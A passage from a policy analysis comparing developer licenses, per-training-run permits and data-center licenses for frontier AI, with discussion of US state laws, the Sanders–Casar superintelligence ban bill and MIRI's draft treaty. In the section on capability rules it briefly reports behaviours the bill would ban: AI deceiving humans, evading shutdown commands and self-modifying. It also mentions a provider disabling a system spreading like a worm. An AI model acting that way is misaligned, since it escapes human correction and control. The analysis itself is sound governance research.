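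The airline comparison works well for a model on the developer's own servers. It works badly for an open-weight model, because the developer no longer runs the service. Even if developers were regulated like banks, individual models would still need testing, because some have dangerous abilities that good management cannot remove.

Under a company-based rule, nobody has to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would let the law require regular reports on any dangerous new abilities in the models a developer trains, stores or deploys. Between reports, the developer would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whether the result was called a new model, an update or a new product. Under a license, though, somebody would still have to say which decisions needed permission, and "substantial"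 would be as open to dispute as it is under the House draft's rule on modifications.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger, which they offer only as an illustration, would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. "Covered" research means, roughly, work on models that learn from broad datasets to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. Chip makers and cloud providers would therefore not need to comply unless they also did such research. This makes the trigger clearer than Representative Jayapal's bill, which leaves "AI company" undefined.

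Turning the trigger into a license would take extra drafting, because a company whose budget overran could become an unlicensed operator without doing anything new. Aviation regulators avoid this by making an airline apply at least 90 days before it intends to start flying. An AI law could similarly require a company to apply when its spending passed, say, half the threshold.

### Company size in state law

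State legislators have already used company size to decide which duties a developer has. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

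New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of $100 million in compute costs, but later amendments adopted California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also bases its threshold on company size. None of these laws creates a license, so a developer that crosses the threshold can keep working.

Revenue is an odd measure of danger. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars from investors but had nothing to sell yet would escape California's heavier duties, even if it were training one of the largest models in the world. Ball and Ramakrishnan's measure, research spending, would cover that company.

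### The cheap entrant below the line

Any size threshold will miss a small company with a dangerous model. The final version of SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company could train several such models in a year and still spend less than $1 billion on research. It could also start with somebody else's open-weight model and spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan's own example of a stolen algorithmic secret strengthens the objection, because the thief would get the benefit of the research without paying for it.

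In reply to this objection, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that companies at the frontier will still pose distinctive risks, so rules for those companies will be necessary even if they are not enough. For dangerous systems behind the frontier, they concede that "we do not have any very good answer". They think restrictions on the use and possession of powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

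The gap matters more for a license than for a reporting law, which leaves the government without some information about the companies it misses. A company missed by a licensing law can legally build the same kind of model that its larger rival needs permission to build, so some developers would have a good reason to stay just under the threshold.

Combining triggers closes part of the gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could cover all of a company's risky activities once it had trained a single model with 10^26 operations or $100 million in compute. They also mention combining a model threshold with a spending threshold. The law's reach would then depend heavily on whether a company had to meet both thresholds or just one.

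| Developer | Over $1 billion a year in research spending | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations or $1 billion in research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company selling frontier models | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with billions to spend, no sales and a 10^26 model | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Small company that trains one 10^26 model cheaply | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
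| Small company that fine-tunes a powerful open-weight model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Covering the last company would require a trigger based on what its model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge in a note that it might be reasonable to cover any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities. But they caution in their main text that developers might stop looking for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law. Government testers could do some of the looking, as the National Security Agency does for hacking ability under Executive Order 14409, but only for models they know about.

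### Subsidiaries, partnerships and foreign companies

A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick. Banking regulators test for common control, labor law treats closely connected firms as one enterprise, and courts sometimes disregard the separation between a company and its owners. With only a few companies at the frontier, an artificial split would also be easy to notice. Officials judging an airline's fitness likewise collect information about its subsidiaries, its predecessors and any company with significant influence over it, according to the eCFR.

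Legitimate partnerships are harder to handle. Suppose six independent companies each contribute $200 million to train one shared model. Together they spend $1.2 billion, but nobody controls the group and no member reaches the $1 billion threshold. To cover the model, the law would have to treat the project itself as the developer. The FAA faces a related problem when one airline leases an aircraft and its crew to another. It decides which airline has operational control and records the decision in both airlines' operations specifications. An AI regulator could similarly decide who counts as the developer in a joint project, or when a cloud company sells access to somebody else's model.

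Foreign developers are a more serious difficulty. U.S. citizens must control an American airline, and foreign carriers fly into the country under separate rules. Congress could similarly require a license from any company that serves American customers, wherever it trains its models, and enforce the requirement by penalizing businesses that buy from unlicensed developers, as Hadfield suggests for registration. But American inspectors could not inspect a laboratory in China at will. They would also struggle to verify its research budget, especially if a government supplied cheap chips or electricity. A model license has an advantage here because the regulator can at least test the model the company wants to sell.

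### Incumbents and political favor

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high spending threshold exempts start-ups and so reduces the pressure toward a concentrated market. That is a good argument for disclosure rules, but a license would require a growing company to ask for permission just as it was becoming a serious competitor to companies that already had it. A test of managerial experience would add to the problem, because most people with experience running a frontier developer work for the existing ones.

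The SkyWest Charter case suggests what newcomers might face under licensing. The docket for the company's application dates from 2022, and unions were still objecting in February 2025, according to the Department of Transportation (2025). SkyWest Charter wanted to operate under the rules for smaller carriers, but promised to follow several of the stricter rules for large airlines, including those on pilots' rest. Opponents replied that airlines bound by the stricter rules would face unfair competition and might have to move some of their own flights to the looser rules. They also made a safety argument, which may have been a good one, but the case shows that a licensing procedure gives people with a stake in the existing industry a formal way to resist a newcomer.

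Regulators can reduce this effect by letting newcomers start small. The Department of Transportation may limit the number, type or size of a new airline's aircraft and lift the limits once the company shows that it can handle more. A new AI developer could get a provisional license that caps its training compute or its number of customers. Dropping the financial test would also help, and the NRC's staff found little evidence to support that test.

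The other worry is that politicians would use the license to reward friends and punish critics. A developer license is more tempting for this than a model license because withdrawing it threatens the company's whole business. Representative Jayapal's bill would be especially open to this abuse, since Congress itself would charter the largest companies. Legislators can vote against a charter for any reason, so a company that had annoyed the majority party might have trouble renewing its charter.

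The airline system has better protections. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 44705. Air carrier operating certificates*, the FAA "shall issue" a certificate when it finds that the applicant is properly equipped and able to operate safely, so officials may not refuse a qualified airline because they dislike its owners. If the FAA wants to change an airline's operations specifications, it normally has to give written notice and allow at least seven days for a response. The change takes effect no sooner than 30 days after the airline is notified of the decision, and a petition for reconsideration suspends the change. In an emergency the FAA can act the same day, but it must explain why. An airline must also wait two years before a former FAA inspector who oversaw it can represent it before the agency, which limits favoritism toward airlines.

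Reactor licensing leaves more room for judgment. The NRC must decide whether granting a license would, in its opinion, be "inimical to the common defense and security". An AI law would probably need a similar clause, because a technically excellent developer might be under the influence of a hostile government. An administration could abuse this clause more easily than any other, since the evidence behind a security finding is often secret. Congress could require the regulator to show that evidence to a judge, in closed session if necessary, before refusing or revoking a license on security grounds.

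## Permitting each training run

A training-run permit would require a company to get approval for each training run, whereas a developer license would let an approved company decide for itself what to train next. The regulator would have to decide whether to grant each permit before the model existed.

### From application to stop order

The developer would declare how many computing operations it planned to use, where, and over what dates. It would say whether it was training from scratch or from existing weights, and what the model was for, since a weather model raises different concerns from a general-purpose agent. It would also list who could copy the weights and explain how it would detect a theft. Finally, it would state which dangerous abilities it would test for, when it would test, and which results would make it stop.

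Officials would compare the planned run with runs they already knew. Using twice the compute of a well-understood model is a modest step, but using thirty times as much goes beyond anyone's experience, and officials could ask for tighter security or more frequent tests. The permit would cap the number of operations, and the developer would need an amendment to exceed the cap.

Developers already save checkpoints to protect themselves against hardware failures, so the permit could require tests on some of them without disrupting training. Scheduling the tests by compute used would work better than scheduling them by date. A permit for 8 × 10^26 operations might require tests at 10^26, 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26, and again at the end. If a test found an ability the application had not predicted, such as real skill at designing pathogens, the developer would have to stop training, secure the saved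 weights and ask for a new decision.

Stopping a training run costs money, but the developer can resume it later from the last checkpoint. If each chip rents for an assumed $2 an hour, 50,000 idle chips cost $2.4 million a day. The developer could use some of them for other work, but it would still want an answer within days. A regulator that took months would in practice be refusing permission.

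A model halfway through pretraining follows instructions badly, so it may fail a test that it would pass after a few weeks of post-training. Testers would need to briefly post-train each checkpoint first, and even then they would learn only the minimum the model can do.

### Why act before the model exists

A permit for a training run applies before the weights exist, when nobody can steal them or use them inside the company. Every other kind of approval comes after the developer has a dangerous model to guard. Even a model license that covers internal deployment takes effect only once the weights exist.

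The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, shows what a check after training can miss. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a federal testing program and hand over any material it requested, including code and weights. They could not deploy a system without complying. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), welcomes the bill as a first step but objects that it requires no disclosure before training or internal use. MIRI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, argues that a superintelligent system would threaten everyone even before its developer deployed it internally.

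Large runs are also expensive, which makes them hard to hide. With chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours, or $56 million at the assumed price. A company spending that much leaves contracts, invoices and a large electricity bill. Refusing a permit at this stage doesn't disrupt customers, because nobody is using the model yet.

The drawback is that officials would have no model to test yet. Approving a run would therefore mean judging that the developer was ready for surprises, and someone would still have to examine the finished model.

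Policy groups have proposed training permits for several years. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a model bill, combined permits with hardware monitoring and a new federal agency, according to the summary in thezvi's *RTFB*. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), the campaign group ControlAI proposed requiring developers to get a license before starting a training run above a compute threshold, with separate licenses for large data centers and for new applications of approved models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would limit the scale of training and could postpone superintelligence for decades.

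### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 (S. 5493) on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day. Despite the title, much of the bill deals with AI that falls short of superintelligence. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House version generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations. A secretary of artificial intelligence, heading a new cabinet department, would adjust that threshold every year.

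Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, the bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, and bar companies from deploying systems they had not already released. "Fully staffed" is an odd condition, because agencies often have vacancies. A president who disliked the department could prolong this pause by leaving posts empty, but one who wanted the pause to end would have a strong reason to fill them.

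If read literally, the ban on modification would also prohibit repairs. If attackers found a way to make a released model help with a cyberattack, the developer could not retrain the model to resist that method and would have to rely on outside filters or withdraw the model. The ban would also apply to changes of any size, so a business that fine-tuned a covered open-weight model on its own documents would break the law. An exception for security fixes, with notice to the department, would remove the worst of this problem.

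After the pause, a company would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the first step as government authorization to develop a qualifying model. If the department authorized each model separately, that step would work much like a training-run permit, and the approval to deploy would work like a model license. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

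Executives and outsiders who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Employees who did not make the decisions would face a ten-year ban from the industry, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, and the government could dissolve the company and seize its assets. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar call dissolution and seizure "the corporate death penalty" and compare the prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

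There is a practical argument for such severity. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, less than half of what the developer in the earlier example pays each day for its 50,000 chips. A company that expected to beat its rivals might accept the fine as a business expense, but few executives would accept prison. However, prosecutors may hesitate to seek a penalty that harsh for a late form or a miscounted run, so a working permit system would also need ordinary fines.

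Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement.

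Neither version had left committee by November. The House bill is before the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate bill is before the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so they will have to be reintroduced. The sponsors said in September that the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, repeated the demand the day after the election. It is also unclear which committee would take up the bill. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one.

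### What counts as one run

A permit for a training run requires a definition of where the run begins and ends. Engineers do not need a strict definition, and they use the term for anything from an afternoon's experiment to months of pretraining.

Suppose a developer makes one model in the following stages, and the law requires a permit at 10^26 operations. The figures are invented, but each stage is a normal part of developing a model.

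| Stage of the project | Operations | Running total | At or over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful pretraining | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| Post-training before release | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Older model writes synthetic training data | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Updates in the year after release | 2 × 10^25 | 1.35 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Abandoned first attempt at pretraining | 2 × 10^25 | 1.55 × 10^26 | Yes |
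| Small experiments | 4 × 10^25 | 1.95 × 10^26 | Yes |

The same project uses 6 × 10^25 operations or more than three times as many, depending on what officials count. At a threshold of 10^25, as in Sanders and Casar's bill, its developer needs permission however officials count. But the lower threshold moves the dispute over counting to projects a tenth of the size, whose developers can less easily afford lawyers.

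Synthetic data is text or code that one model produces for another to learn from. Producing it is inference, so a rule that counts only the compute used to change the new model's weights would leave it out. That would be a mistake, because a developer could then shift compute from pretraining to preparing better data. A recital in the European Union's AI Act counts synthetic data generation along with pretraining and fine-tuning, as long as it happens before deployment.

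Post-training raises the same question, though less obviously. When a model practices on tasks that a program can grade, it produces many attempts and then adjusts its weights according to the grades. Suppose that two thirds of the post-training compute in the example went into the attempts. If officials left out the attempts, the total for pretraining, post-training and synthetic data would be 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and the project would drop back below the threshold.

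Restarts are easy to handle when a machine breaks and training resumes from the last checkpoint, but harder when the developer chooses to stop. A developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, release it, and six months later continue from the same weights with another 6 × 10^25 under a new product name. Neither stage reaches a permit threshold of 10^26, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26. A permit rule can close this gap by also counting the operations used to train the earlier weights a model was built from, whatever the developer named them, as the House draft does with later fine-tuning.

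Counting only the compute of runs that a model descends from leaves out failed experiments. Researchers learn from those experiments, but they also learn from papers, so learning alone is not a reason to count them. A large failed run still needs its own permit, because it produces weights while it lasts and an official cannot know in advance that it will fail. Under a threshold of 10^25 operations, a developer might have to file ten applications for ten attempts at one design. A single permit for the whole series, with a total compute budget and an expiry date, would be more sensible.

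In continual learning, a model keeps changing its weights while people use it, so training has no end at which a permit could expire. If a developer releases a model at 9 × 10^25 operations and it goes on learning from its users at 10^23 a day, it crosses the 10^26 threshold on the hundredth day, when millions of people may already depend on it. The law would have to require the developer to apply well before that day and then renew the permit at fixed intervals of time or compute. Officials would then be supervising a service, which is closer to how a developer license works.

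A small model trained by a large one is the hardest case for this kind of permit. Suppose a large model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and its developer or a customer then spends 3 × 10^24 using it to generate training data for a small model and 5 × 10^24 training the small model. The total is 8 × 10^24, so no permit is needed even if the threshold is 10^25, although the small model may have learned much of what made the large one dangerous. If officials also count the large model's own training, the total is 2.08 × 10^26, but then every model trained by a large model needs a permit, including one that sorts email.

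New York's legislature tried a compromise in the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, before the later amendments. That version covered a model distilled from a frontier model (trained to imitate it) if the computing cost was more than $5 million. At the assumed price, computing for the student model in this example costs about $4.4 million, so it would not be covered. A dollar limit exempts the email sorter, but it also lets developers avoid coverage by spending just under the limit.

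The best available rule would count all the compute that shaped the weights, including compute used for synthetic data and practice attempts, across every restart and update. Officials would still depend on the developer's records unless they could check them against data center logs, particularly for runs spread across several sites. No way of counting compute works well for distilled models, so the regulator needs another test for them.

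### Reasoning time and falling costs

Even a perfect count of compute would be of little use if compute stopped being a good indicator of danger. Nicholas Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws aimed at the scale of pretraining were in trouble because developers were turning to other ways of improving their models, especially longer reasoning.

A permit can address part of this objection by counting the compute used in post-training. Developers have greatly increased that compute. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported using about as much compute for this kind of post-training as for pretraining. A model has to learn to use a long reasoning time well, and most of that learning happens in runs that a permit could cover.

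The rest of the objection still holds, because the computation a model uses to answer questions doesn't count as training. If a model uses 10^15 operations on a quick answer and a thousand times as many on a careful one, a million careful answers take 10^24 operations. A regulator can only plan for this when issuing the permit, for instance by requiring tests with ten times the reasoning time that the developer plans to offer. Once the run is over, the permit no longer limits how customers use the model.

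The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that training costs would keep falling, so a licensing system that relied on only a few companies being able to afford powerful models would not last. Since then, the most advanced models have become more expensive to train, which suits a permit system, but matching an older model's performance has become much cheaper.

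A compute threshold can become outdated within a few years. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, and an ability first appears in 2026 in a model trained with 10^26 operations. A permit threshold of 10^26 operations would stop covering new models with that ability almost at once, while a threshold of 10^25 would cover them for a little over three years. If the price of computing also halves every two years, matching the ability of the $56 million run would cost less than $1 million by 2030.

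The usual reply is to adjust the threshold, as the secretary of artificial intelligence would do every year under Sanders and Casar's bill, but there are reasons to move it in either direction. Cheaper chips allow more companies to cross 10^25 operations with ordinary products, which favors raising it, while better methods let smaller runs produce dangerous abilities, which favors lowering it. An official who raised it would keep the caseload small but miss smaller runs that could produce last year's dangerous abilities. One who halved it every year would reach about 6 × 10^23 by 2030, a run that about 240 of the chips in the earlier example could finish in a month. Runs of that size are neither expensive nor easy to see, and universities would need permits for theirs.

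This suggests that a permit can keep the government informed about the newest abilities for the few years before they become cheap, but can't keep an ability out of circulation permanently. The early notice gives software companies time to fix weaknesses and health agencies time to prepare.

### Rules about what a model can do

In addition to using compute, Sanders and Casar's bill would ban any system that shows "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. HK01 adds evading shutdown commands, unauthorized cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. The ban would apply to systems of any size, so it would cover the distilled model that every method of counting compute missed.

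A capability rule comes too late to tell a developer whether to apply for a permit. It works better as a stopping rule for a permitted run, under which the developer would test each checkpoint for the listed abilities and stop if it found one. In Sanders and Casar's summary, the department then supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any system that counts as superintelligence.

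The list would need careful drafting. Under a broad reading, a poker program deceives humans, and a coding assistant that edits its own settings modifies its own functions. The definition of superintelligence has already shifted. The sponsors' summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, while the definition Common Dreams reported on September 23 covers those that exceed it across most domains. A developer facing prison needs to know whether its next checkpoint will meet the definition.

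The permit and the ban complement each other where both apply. A permit that lists compulsory tests addresses Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that developers might stop looking for dangerous abilities, and a developer who ran all the tests and reported the results would have a good defense against a charge of recklessness. A small company that fine-tuned an open-weight model with 10^22 operations would never apply for a permit, so nobody would make it run the tests. The ban would still cover it, but officials would probably find out only after someone had used the model.

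## Licensing the data center

Under a training-run permit, officials depend mainly on the developer's own count of its compute. When the developer rents its chips, the company that owns them also records their use for billing. A data center license could require companies that host advanced AI work to keep those records and show them to the regulator.

A data center license would name an operator and a site, as a reactor license does. Legislators would have to set the size above which a site needs a license, measured in chips, operations per second or megawatts, and decide whether the license covers training, inference or both. Covering only training would keep the number of licensed sites small, because inference happens in many more places. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a policy blueprint, points out that data centers in several countries ran OpenAI's GPT-4, and that running a model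 takes less specialized equipment than building one.

### Zoning, power and water permits

Local permission to build a data center became harder to get in 2026. On November 3, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Thornton and Ford (2026) count at least 45 measures in *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where the mayor and the chamber of commerce urged residents to reject the proposal.

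The most common type of measure caps a facility's demand for electricity, typically at 25 megawatts. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections to the power grid during an energy audit, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues' *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*. His elected successor, Gina Hinojosa, wants a moratorium on new projects. Senator Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a national moratorium earlier in the year, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

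These rules protect neighbors and electricity customers and do not depend on what the chips compute. They mostly affect new construction, because state law often protects projects that are already approved. A license to host AI work would apply to existing sites too.

Limiting a data center's electricity does little to limit dangerous training. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a 25-megawatt site can hold about 18,000 chips. At 10^15 operations per second each, they would finish a run of 10^26 operations in a little over two months. Such caps could also make a licensing regulator's work harder by encouraging companies to build many medium-sized sites instead of a few enormous ones.

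### The case for licensing the site

Large data centers are difficult to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia AI chip. It says that a site with more than 100,000 of them can be detected by its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000.

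The equipment is also scarce. Aguirre (2025), in *Chapter 8* of an essay on how to avoid building superintelligence, contrasts it with software, which people can copy at almost no cost and send across any border. Chips can't be sent over the internet, and the regulator can count them, visit them and, if necessary, have their power cut.

A site license also avoids some of the difficulty of defining the other license objects. The data center is still the same facility after the developer fine-tunes its model, restarts a training run or renames its product. A new training method may make a compute threshold for models obsolete, but it still has to run on chips.

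Finally, a cloud provider already controls the developer's access to computing power. It knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, and it can refuse service. Banks do similar work for governments when they verify customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

### Microsoft's blueprint

In May 2023, Microsoft proposed licensing data centers as part of a larger system that would also license developers of highly capable models. Microsoft reasoned that regulators could not enforce model licenses effectively without also licensing the operators of the data centers where developers test or deploy those models.

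To get a license, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly comply with export controls. Once licensed, it would have to help protect the models from attack, exchange information about threats with developers and the regulator, and check who was using a model for sensitive purposes. It might also have to report any use of computing that looked like a large training run.

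Developers, in turn, would have to know which cloud their models ran on and could use only licensed data centers. A developer could also build its own data center and get a license for it. AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, would have to run in licensed facilities whose operators could intervene if the software's own safeguards failed. A utility could get a license for its own equipment instead of renting from a large cloud company. The Northlines reported that Microsoft later made a similar proposal for India.

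Microsoft is one of the largest cloud providers, so it had a commercial interest in data center licensing. Strict security standards would cost it less per customer than they would a small competitor. The standards may still be sound, but a legislature should get advice on them from someone other than the companies that already meet them.

### What a cloud provider can check

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the provider's role in more detail. It proposes that providers secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers tell the government and, in some cases, enforce the rules. For example, a provider could refuse to run an unlicensed model or disable a system that was spreading like a computer worm. The proposal is meant to complement rules for developers.

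Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use the billing records and basic technical measurements they already collect to distinguish a large training run from inference and estimate how much compute a customer has used. Providers cannot see which data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code. Heim and colleagues hope "confidential computing" could eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

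So a provider could catch a developer that declared 8 × 10^25 operations but used 3 × 10^26, though it could not tell whether the resulting model was dangerous. In practice, a data center license would mainly help enforce permits for training runs, or licenses for models and developers.

Telling training apart from inference has also become harder since 2024, because the practice attempts a model makes during post-training are themselves inference. A developer could do much of a model's post-training at a site licensed only for inference unless the operator looked closely.

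The checks are weakest when the developer owns the data center, because the company would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues want the duties to apply there too, so that a developer could not escape them by calling its computing internal. But the developer would control both its own records and the data center's, and could falsify both, so the regulator would need its own inspectors or meters on the site.

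Both proposals regulate companies more than places. Microsoft would license operators, and Heim and colleagues explain in a note that they focus on the legal entity that owns a data center, not its physical location. An operator with a general license could open another building without a new application, whereas a site license would require inspectors to approve the locks, guards and network at each building. Site licenses are safer because model weights would be stolen from a particular building, but they would slow down companies that are building quickly.

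### The threshold in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty comes closer to regulating the site itself. Any cluster of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that the host government had declared to an international body and opened to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find and register the clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval, and broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. Large data centers could stay where they were, but smaller clusters might have to move into bigger facilities, and their owners would then use them remotely.

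The number 16 comes from the treaty's training limits. The treaty would require approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and ban those above 10^24. At half of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the first limit and two years to reach the second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many.

The same reasoning works for any training threshold. Dividing the number of operations by what one chip can do in a year gives the number of chips needed to finish the run in a year. Sites with fewer chips could stay unlicensed because they couldn't finish it in that time. The table assumes 10^15 operations per second per chip, which is close to MIRI's assumption for an H100.

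| Training threshold | Chips that reach it in a year | Difficulty of finding such a site, on MIRI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | About 3,200 | Uncertain; likely easy only at around 10,000 chips |
| 10^25 operations | About 320 | Uncertain to difficult |
| 10^24 operations | About 32 | Difficult |

The case for licensing data centers is strongest at a threshold of 10^26 operations. A country that wanted to catch training runs of 10^24 operations would have to use sales records, informants and searches to find clusters that fit in an ordinary office building.

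As algorithms improve, regulators have to license smaller data centers to cover the same capabilities. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a 3,200-chip threshold would have to fall to about 120 chips after three years. MIRI proposes restricting the research that produces better algorithms, which would be far more intrusive than inspecting buildings.

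A limit on the number of chips or megawatts goes out of date as chips improve, because each new generation performs more operations per chip and per unit of electricity. The treaty avoids this by setting its limit in operations per second. Nvidia's B200, for example, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so eight B200s exceed the treaty's limit, which is equivalent to 16 H100s.

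### American export approval for named data centers

The United States has tried approving individual data centers, but only abroad. American exporters need licenses to send advanced AI chips to many countries. In October 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a faster route for data centers in specified destinations with its rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Once officials approve an operator as a "validated end user", American companies can ship it chips without applying for a license each time.

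According to BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the validated end-user approval covers items for use in specific data centers, and the operator may move them within the country only to another of its own approved locations. Applicants may have to describe their customers, security measures and compliance procedures in detail, and the host government must promise that the technology will be safe and secure, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides who joins or leaves the list of validated end-users, according to BIS.

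A January 2025 rule added "universal" and "national" categories to the data center program, which shifted approval from the site toward the company. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice to exporters, describes national approval as open to data center operators that own their computing capacity, subject to an intensive review by several agencies. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The original program remained on paper, with its application requirements still in the regulations in June 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*.

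The program shows that officials can examine a site, its customers and its security before chips arrive. But officials can enforce it because the United States controls the chips. A domestic license would need a different sanction, such as a ban on operating without a license.

### Why vaccine factories lost their separate license

The United States once licensed the places where some medicines were made as well as the medicines themselves. In 1901, thirteen children in St. Louis died after receiving diphtheria antitoxin contaminated with tetanus. Congress responded with the Biologics Control Act of 1902, which required establishments that made vaccines, serums and similar products to be licensed. Manufacturers later needed a license for each product too, so by the 1990s they had to file one application for the establishment and another for the product.

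In 1996, the FDA stopped requiring an establishment license for several kinds of biotechnology products. The Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 then replaced the separate establishment and product licenses with a single license for all biological products.

The change came partly because laboratory science had improved. The early products were complicated mixtures from animals that no laboratory could analyze fully, so officials had to control how and where companies made them. By the 1990s, laboratories could describe many genetically engineered proteins precisely. Cost and convenience mattered too, since two applications meant duplicate paperwork and conventional drugs had never needed a separate factory license. The old system also put small firms that wanted to hire another company's factory at a disadvantage to companies that owned their own.

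Congress kept regulating the factory through the single license. An applicant must show that the facility meets standards that keep the product safe, pure and potent, and must agree to inspections. An AI law could similarly require the holder of a model or developer license to train and store its weights only in facilities that meet certain standards.

AI models today resemble the antitoxins of 1902 more than the proteins of the 1990s, because testing the finished weights cannot establish everything a model will do. This is a weak argument for licensing the data center separately, because a data center has almost no influence on what a model learns, whereas a dirty factory can spoil a vaccine. The same code and data would produce much the same model in Iowa or Ohio. The building matters because somebody could steal the weights from it, it holds the usage records, and its operator can switch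 off the chips.

The best reason to license data centers separately is that one cloud operator serves many developers, and officials would otherwise inspect the same building again for each developer's application. Where a developer owns its data center and doesn't rent it out, a single license with conditions on the facility, as with biologics, looks better.

### Shared buildings and ordinary computing

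Many data centers hold AI chips alongside equipment for email, banking and websites, and withdrawing a license for the whole building would hurt tenants who had nothing to do with AI. A law could instead license the cluster of connected AI chips. MIRI's draft would have governments try to keep AI chips away from unrelated computers, but says this might be more inconvenient than monitoring mixed sites.

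Defining the chips is harder. Scientists use the same processors to forecast weather and simulate molecules, and the draft concludes that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced ones. Its definition therefore depends on capacity, and it lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of clusters that governments would have to declare. A university could have to apply for a license to run a supercomputer that models ocean currents.

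A lighter duty would suit data centers that host no covered AI work. The operator would register the cluster and state that it hosts none, and would need a license only to start. Occasional checks of usage records could confirm the statement, since a weather simulation and a large training run use the chips and the network between them differently.

### Training spread over many sites

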